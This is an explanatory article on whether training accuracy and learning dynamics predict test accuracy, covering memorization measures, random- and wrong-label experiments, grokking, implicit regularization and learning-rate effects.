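# Training accuracy, learning dynamics and the prediction of test performance

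## What training accuracy measures and what it is asked to predict

A model's training accuracy is the share of its training questions that it answers correctly. Its test accuracy is the share it answers correctly among questions not used in training. The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Neural networks fit examples so readily that training accuracy tends to end near 100%, almost regardless of test accuracy. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) puts the typical figure at 95 to 100%, even where test accuracy is much lower.

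Some researchers have therefore looked for a better predictor earlier in training, before training accuracy reaches its ceiling. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur et al., 2024) claims that the accuracy a language model reaches on training questions before it memorizes their worked solutions closely predicts its test accuracy.

Measuring test accuracy directly requires holding back questions that could have been used for training, and a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, warns that people who keep checking their changes against one test set end up tuning the model to it, and advises them to run the final test once or a very few times. A measure computed on the training questions avoids both problems, and it may also identify the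 particular examples that a model has failed to learn properly.

### One training question

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of text, then train it further to imitate example answers, a step called supervised finetuning (SFT).

Much of the evidence on finetuning comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. People wrote about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They tried to avoid problems that share a template. If the test problems were the training problems with new names and numbers, a good test score would be weak evidence of anything beyond recall.

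In one training problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. The example includes a worked solution, called the target trace, which divides 48 by 2 to get 24, then adds 48 and 24 to get the final answer, 72.

Finetuning on this example goes through the target trace one token at a time. At each position the model sees the question and the correct preceding tokens, and assigns some probability to the token that comes next in the trace. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

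$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question and *y₁* to *y_T* are the tokens of the trace. The learning rate scales how far each update moves the weights. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

Nothing in this loss singles out the final answer. The "72" at the end counts for no more than any other token, so training rewards imitation of the trace while accuracy measures something else. Kang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three sampled responses to the clips problem. One reaches 72 in its own words, starting from the remark that May's sales were half of April's. Another misreads the problem, doubles 48 to get April's sales, and ends at 144. The last reproduces the target trace word for word. Training accuracy counts the paraphrase and the copy as equally correct. (The paraphrase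 does the same arithmetic as the trace. A response that multiplied 48 by 1.5 would take a properly different route, and would score the same again.)

### Measuring answers and measuring imitation

An experimenter measures a finetuned model's training accuracy by sampling responses to the training questions and checking the final answers. The result depends slightly on the sampling method. Kang and colleagues average over several responses sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which leaves some randomness in the choice of tokens. For test accuracy, Cobbe and colleagues take a single response at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Both methods check only the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

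Token accuracy is a different quantity, though people sometimes call it training accuracy too. It is the share of tokens in the training solutions that the model ranks first when shown the preceding tokens. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation because training already produces the probabilities, and Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely available finetuning tool, logs it automatically. But the model always sees the correct preceding tokens, so an early mistake can't cause later ones, as it can when the model writes a solution by itself. In a trace of 100 tokens, a token accuracy of 98% means two misses. If both are choices between "altogether" and "in total", the answer stays the same, but if one is a digit, the answer is probably wrong.

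Perplexity also compares the model with the trace, but uses the probabilities themselves and not just the top rank. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, or equivalently one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin's example is a language of three colour words. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text, as if it were choosing among three equally likely options each time. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has, on the text "red red red red blue", a perplexity of

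$$(0.8^4 \times 0.1)^{-1/5} \approx 1.89$$

A model that assigns probability 1 to every token in a trace has a perplexity of 1. Small departures from 1 add up over a long trace. At a perplexity of 1.05, the model gives a 100-token trace a total probability of under 1%, and at 1.01 about 37%. A perplexity close to 1 therefore shows that the model follows the trace closely at every step, but a random sample may still not match it word for word.

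### Two meanings of memorization

Kang and colleagues count a training example as memorized when the model's perplexity on the target trace is at or below a set threshold. (Their text prints the inequality reversed, but their formula for accuracy before memorization requires this reading.) This definition treats memorization as copying, and checking for it takes one model and one calculation per example.

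A separate line of work asks what would have happened without the example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorization of example *i* by a training procedure *A* on a training set *S* as

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a model *h* trained on the full set gets example *i* right. The second is the same probability for a model trained without that example. If a model is right 95% of the time when trained with the example and 15% of the time when trained without it, the value is 0.8. Feldman suggests a cutoff such as 0.5, so he would count this answer as memorized.

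Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating this leave-one-out value directly for 50,000 examples, to within a standard deviation of 0.1, would take millions of training runs. They instead train a few thousand models on random subsets, each holding 70% of the data, and compare models trained with a given example to models trained without it. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to language models, measuring token accuracy instead of whether a predicted label is correct. They still needed 400 models for each dataset, though the models were small.

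A model can memorize an example in one of these senses without memorizing it in the other. Suppose a model could already solve the clips problem before training on it, and after six epochs recites the target trace. It has memorized the trace in the copying sense, but its final answer would still be correct if the example were removed from training, so the leave-one-out value for that answer is zero. Conversely, a model might get 72 only because the problem was in its training set, but word the solution differently from the target trace. Template text shows the difference in practice. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that near-identical news items about stock options scored only about 0.04 on the leave-one-out measure, since a model can learn the template from the other copies, while an unusual item in capital letters scored 0.65.

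For predicting test accuracy, the leave-one-out meaning has an exact connection to the quantity of interest. Averaged over the training set, the first term of Feldman's formula is training accuracy. In the second term every example is new to the model that faces it, so the average is, in expectation, the test accuracy of a model trained on one example fewer. Average memorization therefore equals the expected generalization gap, provided the test questions come from the same source as the training questions. Rearranged:

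*expected test accuracy = expected training accuracy − average leave-one-out memorization*

Copying has no such identity. Whether it goes along with poor test accuracy is something to find out by experiment.

### What happens at the ceiling

In the rearranged equation, once every run's final training accuracy is close to 100%, nearly all the variation in test accuracy comes from the memorization term, which training accuracy does not measure. This problem is called saturation. Each of the three invented runs below finetunes the same model on 7,500 questions at a different learning rate.

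| Invented run | Final training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.0% | 71% | 28.0 points |
| B | 99.2% | 55% | 44.2 points |
| C | 98.9% | 38% | 60.9 points |

The test accuracies span 33 points and the training accuracies span 0.3, or about 22 questions. Predicting test accuracy from training accuracy would therefore mean multiplying differences by about 110, which would also multiply the sampling noise. With one sampled response per question, chance alone moves a score of 99% by roughly a tenth of a point, which would become an error of about 11 points in the predicted test accuracy. If a second round of sampling gave training accuracies of 98.9%, 99.1% and 99.0%, the correlation between training and test accuracy would go from 0.34 to −0.48 with no change in the models.

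Models with near-perfect training accuracy can differ widely in test accuracy. Kang and colleagues found this among several finetuned versions of one model. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers to 100% training accuracy, with test accuracy ranging from 89% down to 10%, the level of pure guessing. The 10% result came after they replaced the labels with random ones.

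Token accuracy saturates as well. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) finetuned several models on long worked solutions. They held the number of updates fixed, so more epochs meant fewer distinct examples. They tested the models on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions. These tests were out-of-distribution, meaning that the questions came from a different source than the training questions. For Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, token accuracy was 100.0% in runs of 32, 64 and 128 epochs, while average test accuracy was 22.9%, 18.7% and 12.4%, respectively.

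### When training accuracy does inform

Training accuracy can still be useful when it is below its ceiling. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs with another model, Olmo3-7B, token accuracy rose from 75.7% with 1 epoch to 98.0% with 16, and test accuracy rose with each increase, from 17.2% to 38.5%. The relation did not carry over between models, though. Qwen3-4B scored 21.8% on the tests at a token accuracy of 88.5%, while Olmo3-7B scored 27.6% at 84.1%. Token accuracy and test accuracy also both follow the number of epochs, so the pattern does not show that fitting the tokens caused the better answers.

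The other favourable case is when the model has memorized little of its training set, in the leave-one-out sense. By the equation above, training and test accuracy are then nearly equal. The clearest example is the first epoch, when the model has not yet trained on the question it is about to answer, so its accuracy just before the update is effectively test accuracy. After a few more epochs this no longer holds, because the score also counts questions that the model gets right only because it remembers the answers.

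### Correlation, R² and being right about the level

Claims about predictors of test accuracy usually come with one of two statistics. The correlation coefficient *r* measures how closely a set of points follows some straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't matter which line: adding 20 to every prediction leaves *r* unchanged. The coefficient of determination, R², is stricter when the predictions stand as they are:

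$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i - p_i)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}$$

Here *tᵢ* is the test accuracy of run *i*, *pᵢ* the prediction for it, and *t̄* the average test accuracy. Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average for every run gives 0, and worse predictions give a negative number.

The invented runs had test accuracies of 71%, 55% and 38%. A predictor that gives 91%, 75% and 58% ranks them correctly and has a correlation of exactly 1, but its R² is −1.2. A predictor that gives 73%, 53% and 40% is off by two points on each run and has an R² of 0.98. Someone choosing between learning rates could use either. Someone who needs to know whether a model gets half of new questions right would need the second, unless they had measured the first predictor's 20-point offset on a few runs with known test accuracy and the offset stayed the same in later runs.

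Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues report such offsets on three text collections, with average token accuracies of 44.2%, 47.6% and 66.4% on training documents and 27.9%, 31.1% and 49.6% on held-out ones. The correlation across the three pairs is above 0.999. But if training token accuracy is used directly as the prediction of held-out accuracy, its R² is about −2, because it is about 16 or 17 points too high each time. Both statistics rest on only three points, which compare datasets rather than models. The same problem arises when medical statisticians compare instruments. Bland and Altman, in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, call correlation misleading for judging whether two methods agree.

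Many papers compute R² after fitting a line to the points, which makes it equal to *r²* and unaffected if every prediction is off by the same amount. Interpreting a reported R² of 0.9 therefore requires looking at the plot. Kang and colleagues show points close to the line where predicted and actual accuracy are equal, which is stronger evidence than the coefficient alone.

Both statistics also depend on which runs the experimenter includes. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85 overall, but different correlations within separate bands of body mass index. Saturated runs are a similarly restricted range, so a weak correlation among them does not prove that training accuracy is uninformative earlier in training. A wide range can also make a predictor look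 better than it is. The two-point errors that gave an R² of 0.98 above would give −0.5 if the three runs had test accuracies of 73%, 71% and 69%. A sweep that includes some very poor runs can therefore produce a high R² for a predictor that cannot identify the best of the good runs.

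## Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Experimenters can use deliberately wrong labels to distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that has memorized the answers. Training accuracy can't distinguish them when every label is correct. If an experimenter replaces the correct answer to a training question with a random wrong one, a network that follows the rule will still give the correct answer, so a network that gives the wrong one has almost certainly memorized it.

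### Networks that fit random labels

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in two image collections with a random class, then trained several standard networks on each collection without changing the training settings. The collections were CIFAR10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The results below come from runs without regularization, which means techniques that discourage overfitting (weight decay, for instance, pulls the weights towards zero).

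| Network and images | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet, CIFAR10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron with one hidden layer, CIFAR10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
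| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On true labels, training accuracy was at least 99.5% in every row. The chance-level test accuracies in the last column are expected, because random labels teach the network nothing that applies to new images. It was surprising that the networks could fit random labels at all, and that doing so lengthened training by only a small constant factor.

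Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels. Training accuracy still reached 100% at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that ResNet18, another image network, also reached near-perfect training accuracy at every noise level, and that its test accuracy fell as the noise increased.

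The end of training therefore looks much the same whether or not the labels are correct, but the learning process differs somewhat. On random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, and convergence slowed as the share of random labels grew. Zhang and colleagues stressed how small the slowdown was, while other researchers were more interested in the fact that it occurred.

### Simple patterns before noise

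Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, argued that networks treat real and random data differently, starting in the first epoch. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, whereas error rates varied much less between examples of random data. Shared patterns in the real data would explain this, because an example that fits a common pattern is easy to learn from almost any starting point, while an arbitrary label has to be learned individually.

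They then gave 20% to 80% of the training examples random labels, on CIFAR10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Throughout training they tracked validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out examples with correct labels). It peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fit the random labels. The best model in such a run comes partway through training, at a point that can't be determined from final training accuracy.

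The speed of memorization also depended on the training settings. Dropout, a regularizer that switches off random parts of the network at each update, made a network fit random labels less well but barely changed its validation accuracy on real data.

A validation peak is only indirect evidence of what happens to the mislabelled examples, but Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked those examples directly in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR10 labels at random and trained a ResNet-34. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images and only later switched to the wrong labels.

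Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that each example changes the weights in proportion to the network's current error on it. Early in training, the errors are all of similar size, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the updates. Once the network fits those examples, their errors shrink towards zero, and most of the remaining change comes from the wrongly labelled examples. They proved that a simple linear classifier goes through the same two stages.

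### Wrong sums in a small language model

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, applied the design to small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their first task was four-digit addition. The training set had 40,000 sums of two numbers between 1000 and 4999, and the validation set had another 10,000. In 5% of the training examples, they replaced the answer with a random number that differed from the true sum in every digit. For example, one reads 3012+2473=7143, where the true sum is 5485.

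The second task was two-hop reasoning about invented people. The model reads separate statements that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and has to answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The dataset had 6,400 training questions, 1,600 validation questions and 4,000 sentences stating single facts. Again, 5% of the training answers were wrong.

Du and colleagues scored the model's answers to the corrupted training questions against both the true answers, which it had never seen, and the wrong answers it was training on. In the addition task, its accuracy against the true answers reached about 100% by step 4,000. After about step 5,000, this accuracy began to fall and accuracy against the wrong answers began to rise. By the end of training, the model reproduced nearly all the wrong answers but still got nearly all validation sums right. The two-hop model went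 through the same stages, though its accuracy against the true answers never reached 100%.

Before the switch, accuracy against the true answers closely matched validation accuracy in both tasks. Du and colleagues connect this to Kang and colleagues' finding that accuracy on training questions before memorization predicts test accuracy. The match is partly to be expected, because the true sum of a corrupted example never appears in training. The example is effectively a held-out question, and differs from a validation question only in that training pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. This push had no visible effect on the curves for about 4,000 steps, or about 200 epochs. The result is good evidence about the order of learning but weaker evidence about predicting test performance, since it compares two curves within a run and does not rank different models by their eventual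 test accuracy.

Ordinary training accuracy would have been misleading here, because it is scored against the labels as given. A model that answered every sum correctly would get only 95%. The rise from 95% to 100% came entirely from memorizing the wrong labels.

All these accuracies are for the first token of the answer, which in the addition task is the first digit. Predicting this digit is easier than predicting the whole sum, but not trivial. Du and colleagues calculate that a simple model that learned only which leading digits go together would get about 50% on the validation sums, because it would not know when to carry.

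### The correct computation survives memorization

After memorization, the addition model answered mislabeled questions with the wrong sums. But when Du and colleagues appended the correct first digit to the prompt, the model completed the rest of the true sum almost perfectly, so it could evidently still add these numbers.

They also looked for the true answer inside the network. A transformer processes its input in successive layers, and a method called the logit lens applies the model's final readout step to an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. One layer before the end of the four-layer addition model, this gave the true first digit for about 50% of the corrupted examples and the memorized one for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So the model computes something close to the right answer and then overwrites it. For the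 two-hop task, they trained a simple classifier to read the true answer from the model's internal state. At one of the middle layers it succeeded over 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, which is clear evidence that some information about the true answer is present but hardly evidence that the full answer is.

The model might compute the true answer but no longer use it. Du and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the computation. Answering the question about Adam correctly requires identifying Drew first, but the model could in principle link the question directly to a memorized wrong name. Yet when they erased the information about the intermediate person from the model's internal state, the memorized wrong answers also became substantially less probable, which showed that the model relied partly on its reasoning to recall them. The effect was smaller than for correct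 answers to validation questions.

In the addition model, the memorized wrong answers were traced to small changes in single neurons. For example, the training set gave 3536+4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The most influential neuron for this example normally responds to sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. Its response to the example dropped from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern stayed much the same. Putting neuron activations from an early checkpoint into the final model sharply weakened the memorized answers but left validation accuracy at 100%. This helps explain how a model can store 2,000 wrong sums without losing the ability to add.

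### What a wrong label isolates

The design depends on the wrong labels being random. If every picture of a 3 carried the label 4, a network could learn that as a rule and apply it to new pictures. Even labels that look random can contain a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, gave every MNIST training image a label drawn at random from the nine wrong classes. The network in effect learned to avoid the correct digit, and its test accuracy fell to 0.5%, compared with 10.1% when they drew the labels from all ten classes.

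With less extreme label corruption, the same study tested whether fitted errors carry over to new images. It measured how much information a network's predictions contain about the wrong labels beyond what the true class provides. This information increased on the training images as the network fitted more of the wrong labels. It stayed near zero on test images with freshly drawn wrong labels, so the fitted errors were specific to the training examples, as the design requires.

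Kang and colleagues finetuned on correct solutions, which offer no such separation, so results from wrong labels support their measure only by analogy.

The analogy is also loose. The main models in *Reason to Rote* had four or eight layers and started from random weights, whereas a language model has usually been trained on arithmetic long before finetuning begins. Du and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer analysis with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights, and found the same overwriting, but they trained that model from scratch too. Their models answered without writing out any steps. The label noise was low. They report similar results at 2%, 5% and 10%, and acknowledge that generalization would eventually collapse with more. Both tasks are also synthetic, with a clean rule that covers every uncorrupted example. Real training sets contain ambiguous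 questions and rare facts, for which learning is much harder to distinguish from memorizing.

### Grokking

Some networks go through the stages in the opposite order. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights on tables of simple operations. One was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. In this system, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The model received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn about the numbers only from the equations. It trained on half of the table and had to fill in the other half.

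Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. When a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training set, this is called grokking.

A forecast made at step 1,000 would have been badly wrong about how this run ended. Training accuracy was at its ceiling, and what the model got right before it memorized the answers would have suggested that it had learned no rule. That would have been accurate at the time and for tens of thousands of steps afterwards, but the model eventually generalized. For one more complicated operation, Power and colleagues saw no generalization within their training budget, even with 95% of the table as training data. Shortly after fitting its training set, a run that will eventually grok can have the same training accuracy and the same poor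 validation accuracy as one that won't.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that generalization does not always come first, citing grokking as a well-documented counterexample. The delay in generalization depends on the training set-up as well as the task. Power and colleagues found that long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. For one operation, when training used 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the training and validation curves stayed closer together. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other settings. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) relate the delay to the overall size of the weights. They induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic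 tasks where it was first observed.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on half of a modular addition table, with 35% of the training answers replaced at random. Without regularization, a network could memorize the wrong answers and still get nearly 100% on the test set. With enough weight decay, training accuracy first rose to 100% and the network grokked the rule. Then it unlearned the wrong answers, and training accuracy dropped to about 65% while test accuracy stayed at 100%, a generalization gap of about −35 points. The identity between this gap and average leave-one-out memorization does not apply here, because the training and test answers no longer come from the same source. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training accuracy would have meant choosing a network that still had all the wrong answers memorized.

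Even in the first few epochs, networks do not always fit the true labels faster. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular addition with wrong labels and found that accuracy on the mislabelled examples rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the clean ones. This held for every optimizer they tried. The task does not seem to explain the order. Until a network finds the rule, correct modular sums are no more predictable than wrong ones, so the two accuracies should rise together. Liu and Lu also found the same order on MNIST, where Arpit and colleagues had seen networks learn simple patterns first. They attribute it to full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, and argue that a mislabelled example can then affect the update more than a clean one.

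Liu and Lu's networks also learned more than their accuracy indicated. A network that solves modular addition represents the numbers as waves of particular frequencies. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. Training with 80% wrong labels badly corrupted the network's ordinary answers, but the filtered version still reached near-perfect test accuracy. Using this filter requires already knowing what form the solution takes. When they tried to separate the rule from the noise without that knowledge, by removing whole neurons, they recovered much less.

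## Theoretical reasons why the path of training says more than its end

Networks trained on wrong labels can match every training answer with or without learning the rule. The same is true of networks trained on correct labels, because many functions answer any finite set of training questions correctly but give different answers to new ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review the current state of this problem in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. "Benign interpolation" means that a network fits its training data perfectly and still generalizes well.

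### Many perfect fits

Models that fit the training data equally well can make different predictions on new inputs. Suppose a model predicts $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and answer 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit this example exactly, including (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). For the new input (1, 0), these weights predict 1, 3 and 5. The training error is zero in each case, so it gives no reason to prefer one fit over another.

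Gradient descent still ends at one particular fit. Every step on this example moves the weights along the direction (1, 2), so from (0, 0) they can reach only the fit (1, 2). This fit has the smallest norm, or shortest weight vector. Starting from (4, −2) leads to (5, 0) instead. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that in a linear least-squares problem with more weights than examples, gradient descent started at zero with infinitesimally small steps finds the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Researchers call this effect implicit regularization because it comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty added to the loss.

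Classical learning theory mostly avoids the question of which fit training finds by limiting the model class, the set of functions that a model can express. If the class is simple enough, then with enough data every function in it has nearly the same accuracy on training and test questions, so training accuracy is a good guide to test accuracy. The class for neural networks is far too large for this. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the random-label experiments also count against the idea that training only reaches a small, simple part of the class, because such a part could not have fitted random labels.

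So the explanation has to involve which fit training selects. A popular answer is that training tends to find simple functions, such as smooth ones or ones with a small norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues say they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization, the way classical theory links the simplicity of a class of functions to it. Some guarantees apply to individual networks, but they are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under a prior, and that is an assumption about the problem.

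Simplicity also depends on how one describes the function. In the two-weight example, measuring *x₂* in units ten times larger turns the training input into (1, 0.2). The smallest-norm fit is then about (4.81, 0.96), and its prediction for (1, 0) is 4.81 instead of 1, even though the data and the preference for a small norm are the same. The path of training therefore determines which fit a model ends with, but a good result still depends on whether the kind of fit that path tends to produce suits the task.

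### How the learning rate selects a fit

In the linear example, the learning rate does not affect the final weights, as long as training converges. In a network with several layers it can, because what the network learns early affects what it learns later.

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, proved this for a two-layer network trained on artificial data with two patterns. One follows a simple rule but is noisy, so a network needs many examples to learn it well. The other needs a more complicated rule but varies little, so a network can memorize it from a few examples. In their illustration, 20% of the training examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the memorizable one, and 60% both.

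With a small learning rate, the network quickly learns the memorizable pattern. It then correctly classifies the 60% of examples that contain both patterns, so they contribute almost nothing to further updates, and the network has to learn the noisy pattern from the 20% that contain only that pattern. With a large initial rate, the updates are too noisy for the network to retain the memorizable pattern, so it learns the noisy one from 80% of the data. It learns the memorizable pattern after the rate drops. Both networks end with a low training loss, but the one that started with the large rate has a provably lower test error.

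Li and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect with real images by adding a small, easily memorized patch to CIFAR-10. About 20% of the images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch, and 64% showed the original image with a patch. A network trained with a small learning rate learned the patch almost immediately and reached 70% accuracy on clean validation images, compared with around 83% when trained on the ordinary dataset. With a large initial learning rate, the network did not use the patch until the rate dropped.

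Their results also show that early accuracy can mislead a forecast. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a run with an initial learning rate of 0.01 was ahead of a run with 0.1 in both training and validation accuracy until epoch 60, when the rate first dropped. After that, the 0.1 run overtook it. Someone who compared the two at epoch 50 would have picked the wrong one, even with a perfect measurement of test accuracy.

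Later work often explains the effect of the learning rate through the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, in a direction with curvature *λ*, the loss at distance *d* is about *λd²*/2 and its gradient is *λd*. A step with learning rate *η* therefore changes the distance to

$$d_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,d$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the curvature *λ* is below 2/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate. Large learning rates therefore keep gradient descent from settling in sharp minima. The curvature must be below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 200 at 0.01.

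Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, found a case in which the remaining flat minima don't generalize better. They trained a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict the next item. Under a condition on the data, all perfect fits in their set-up respond identically to sequences up to the training length but can differ arbitrarily on longer ones. Learning rates large enough for training to reach the 2/*η* limit gave worse predictions on longer sequences than smaller rates did, and raising the rate further made the predictions even worse. They note that earlier experiments with transformers had found the opposite.

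Test accuracy does not always rise with the learning rate, even on easy image tasks. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports MNIST test accuracies of 96.8% at a rate of 0.001, 98.5% at 0.05 and 97.7% at 0.1, from one run each. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves that under logistic loss, which is common in classification, perfect fits can be arbitrarily flat, so ruling out sharp minima may rule out very little. According to *Flatland* (2026), existing proofs that large steps help rest on specific assumptions, and papers disagree on what counts as large. The learning rate clearly can affect which fit training reaches, but no general theorem establishes whether a higher rate leads to a better one.

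### Predictions made before the first update

The simplest link between the path of training and test accuracy needs no theory of minima. Suppose a model goes through its training questions once, in random order. Let $w_{i-1}$ be its weights after the first *i* − 1 questions, and let *aᵢ* be 1 if it answers question *i* correctly just before training on it, and 0 otherwise. Question *i* has had no influence on these weights, and it comes from the same source as the test questions. For this model it simply is a test question:

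$$\mathbb{E}[a_i \mid w_{i-1}] = \text{test accuracy of } w_{i-1}$$

Averaging over the whole pass gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{test accuracy of } w_{i-1}\right]$$

This holds for any network, learning rate or loss. But the average covers the whole pass, so it can differ from the model's accuracy at the end. If test accuracy rises steadily from 20% to 60% during a pass through 7,500 questions, the average is 40%. The expected average over only the last 500 questions is within about 1.3 points of the final 60%, but it has a sampling error of about 2.2 points.

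The argument fails on the second pass because the weights now depend on question *i*. The extreme case is a program that stores every answer in a table and guesses when a question isn't there. Its training accuracy rises from the level of guessing on the first pass to 100% on the second, while its test accuracy stays at the level of guessing. For less extreme learners, the excess of training accuracy over test accuracy is the leave-one-out memorization that Feldman defined.

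The equality can remain approximately true long after the proof stops applying, as it did for the mislabelled sums in Du and colleagues' addition task. Kang and colleagues' measure similarly relies on a training question working roughly like a test question until the model can reproduce its target trace. No theorem guarantees this, and training on an example may change the model's final answer well before the perplexity of the trace falls below the threshold.

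### The same learner with fresh data

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, asked how much difference the repetition makes. They compared an ordinary training run with a hypothetical run that has the same network, learning-rate schedule and number of updates but gets new examples at every step. If *f_t* is the ordinary model after *t* updates and *f_t*^fresh its counterpart, then

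$$\text{error}(f_t) = \text{error}(f_t^{\text{fresh}}) + \left[\text{error}(f_t) - \text{error}(f_t^{\text{fresh}})\right]$$

All the errors here are test errors. The bracket, which Nakkiran and colleagues call the bootstrap error, is the amount by which reusing data raises test error. The equation is true by definition, like the more familiar split of test error into training error and generalization gap. Unlike that split, it is still informative when training error is zero if the bracket is small, because test error then depends mainly on how quickly the network learns from fresh data.

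Measuring the bracket takes a very large dataset, because a fresh-data run needs 5 million images to match an ordinary run of 100 epochs on 50,000. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore generated about 6 million images resembling CIFAR-10 with an image-generating model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They measured soft error, which is one minus the probability a network gives to the correct label. They stopped both runs when the ordinary run's training error fell below 1%, or after 100 epochs if it never did.

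The two runs ended with similar soft errors for a range of standard networks and for initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with between 70,000 and 5.5 million weights, the two runs' results were often within 3% of each other. One comparison used a convolutional network and a fully connected network that could express every function the convolutional one could. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network generalized much better and learned much faster from fresh data.

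The second dataset had 155,000 real photographs of hunting dogs and birds. The ordinary runs used 10,000 of them for 120 epochs. The "fresh" runs went through the full set just under eight times, using randomly cropped and flipped versions, so the comparison here is only approximate. The errors of the ordinary and "fresh" runs were again close.

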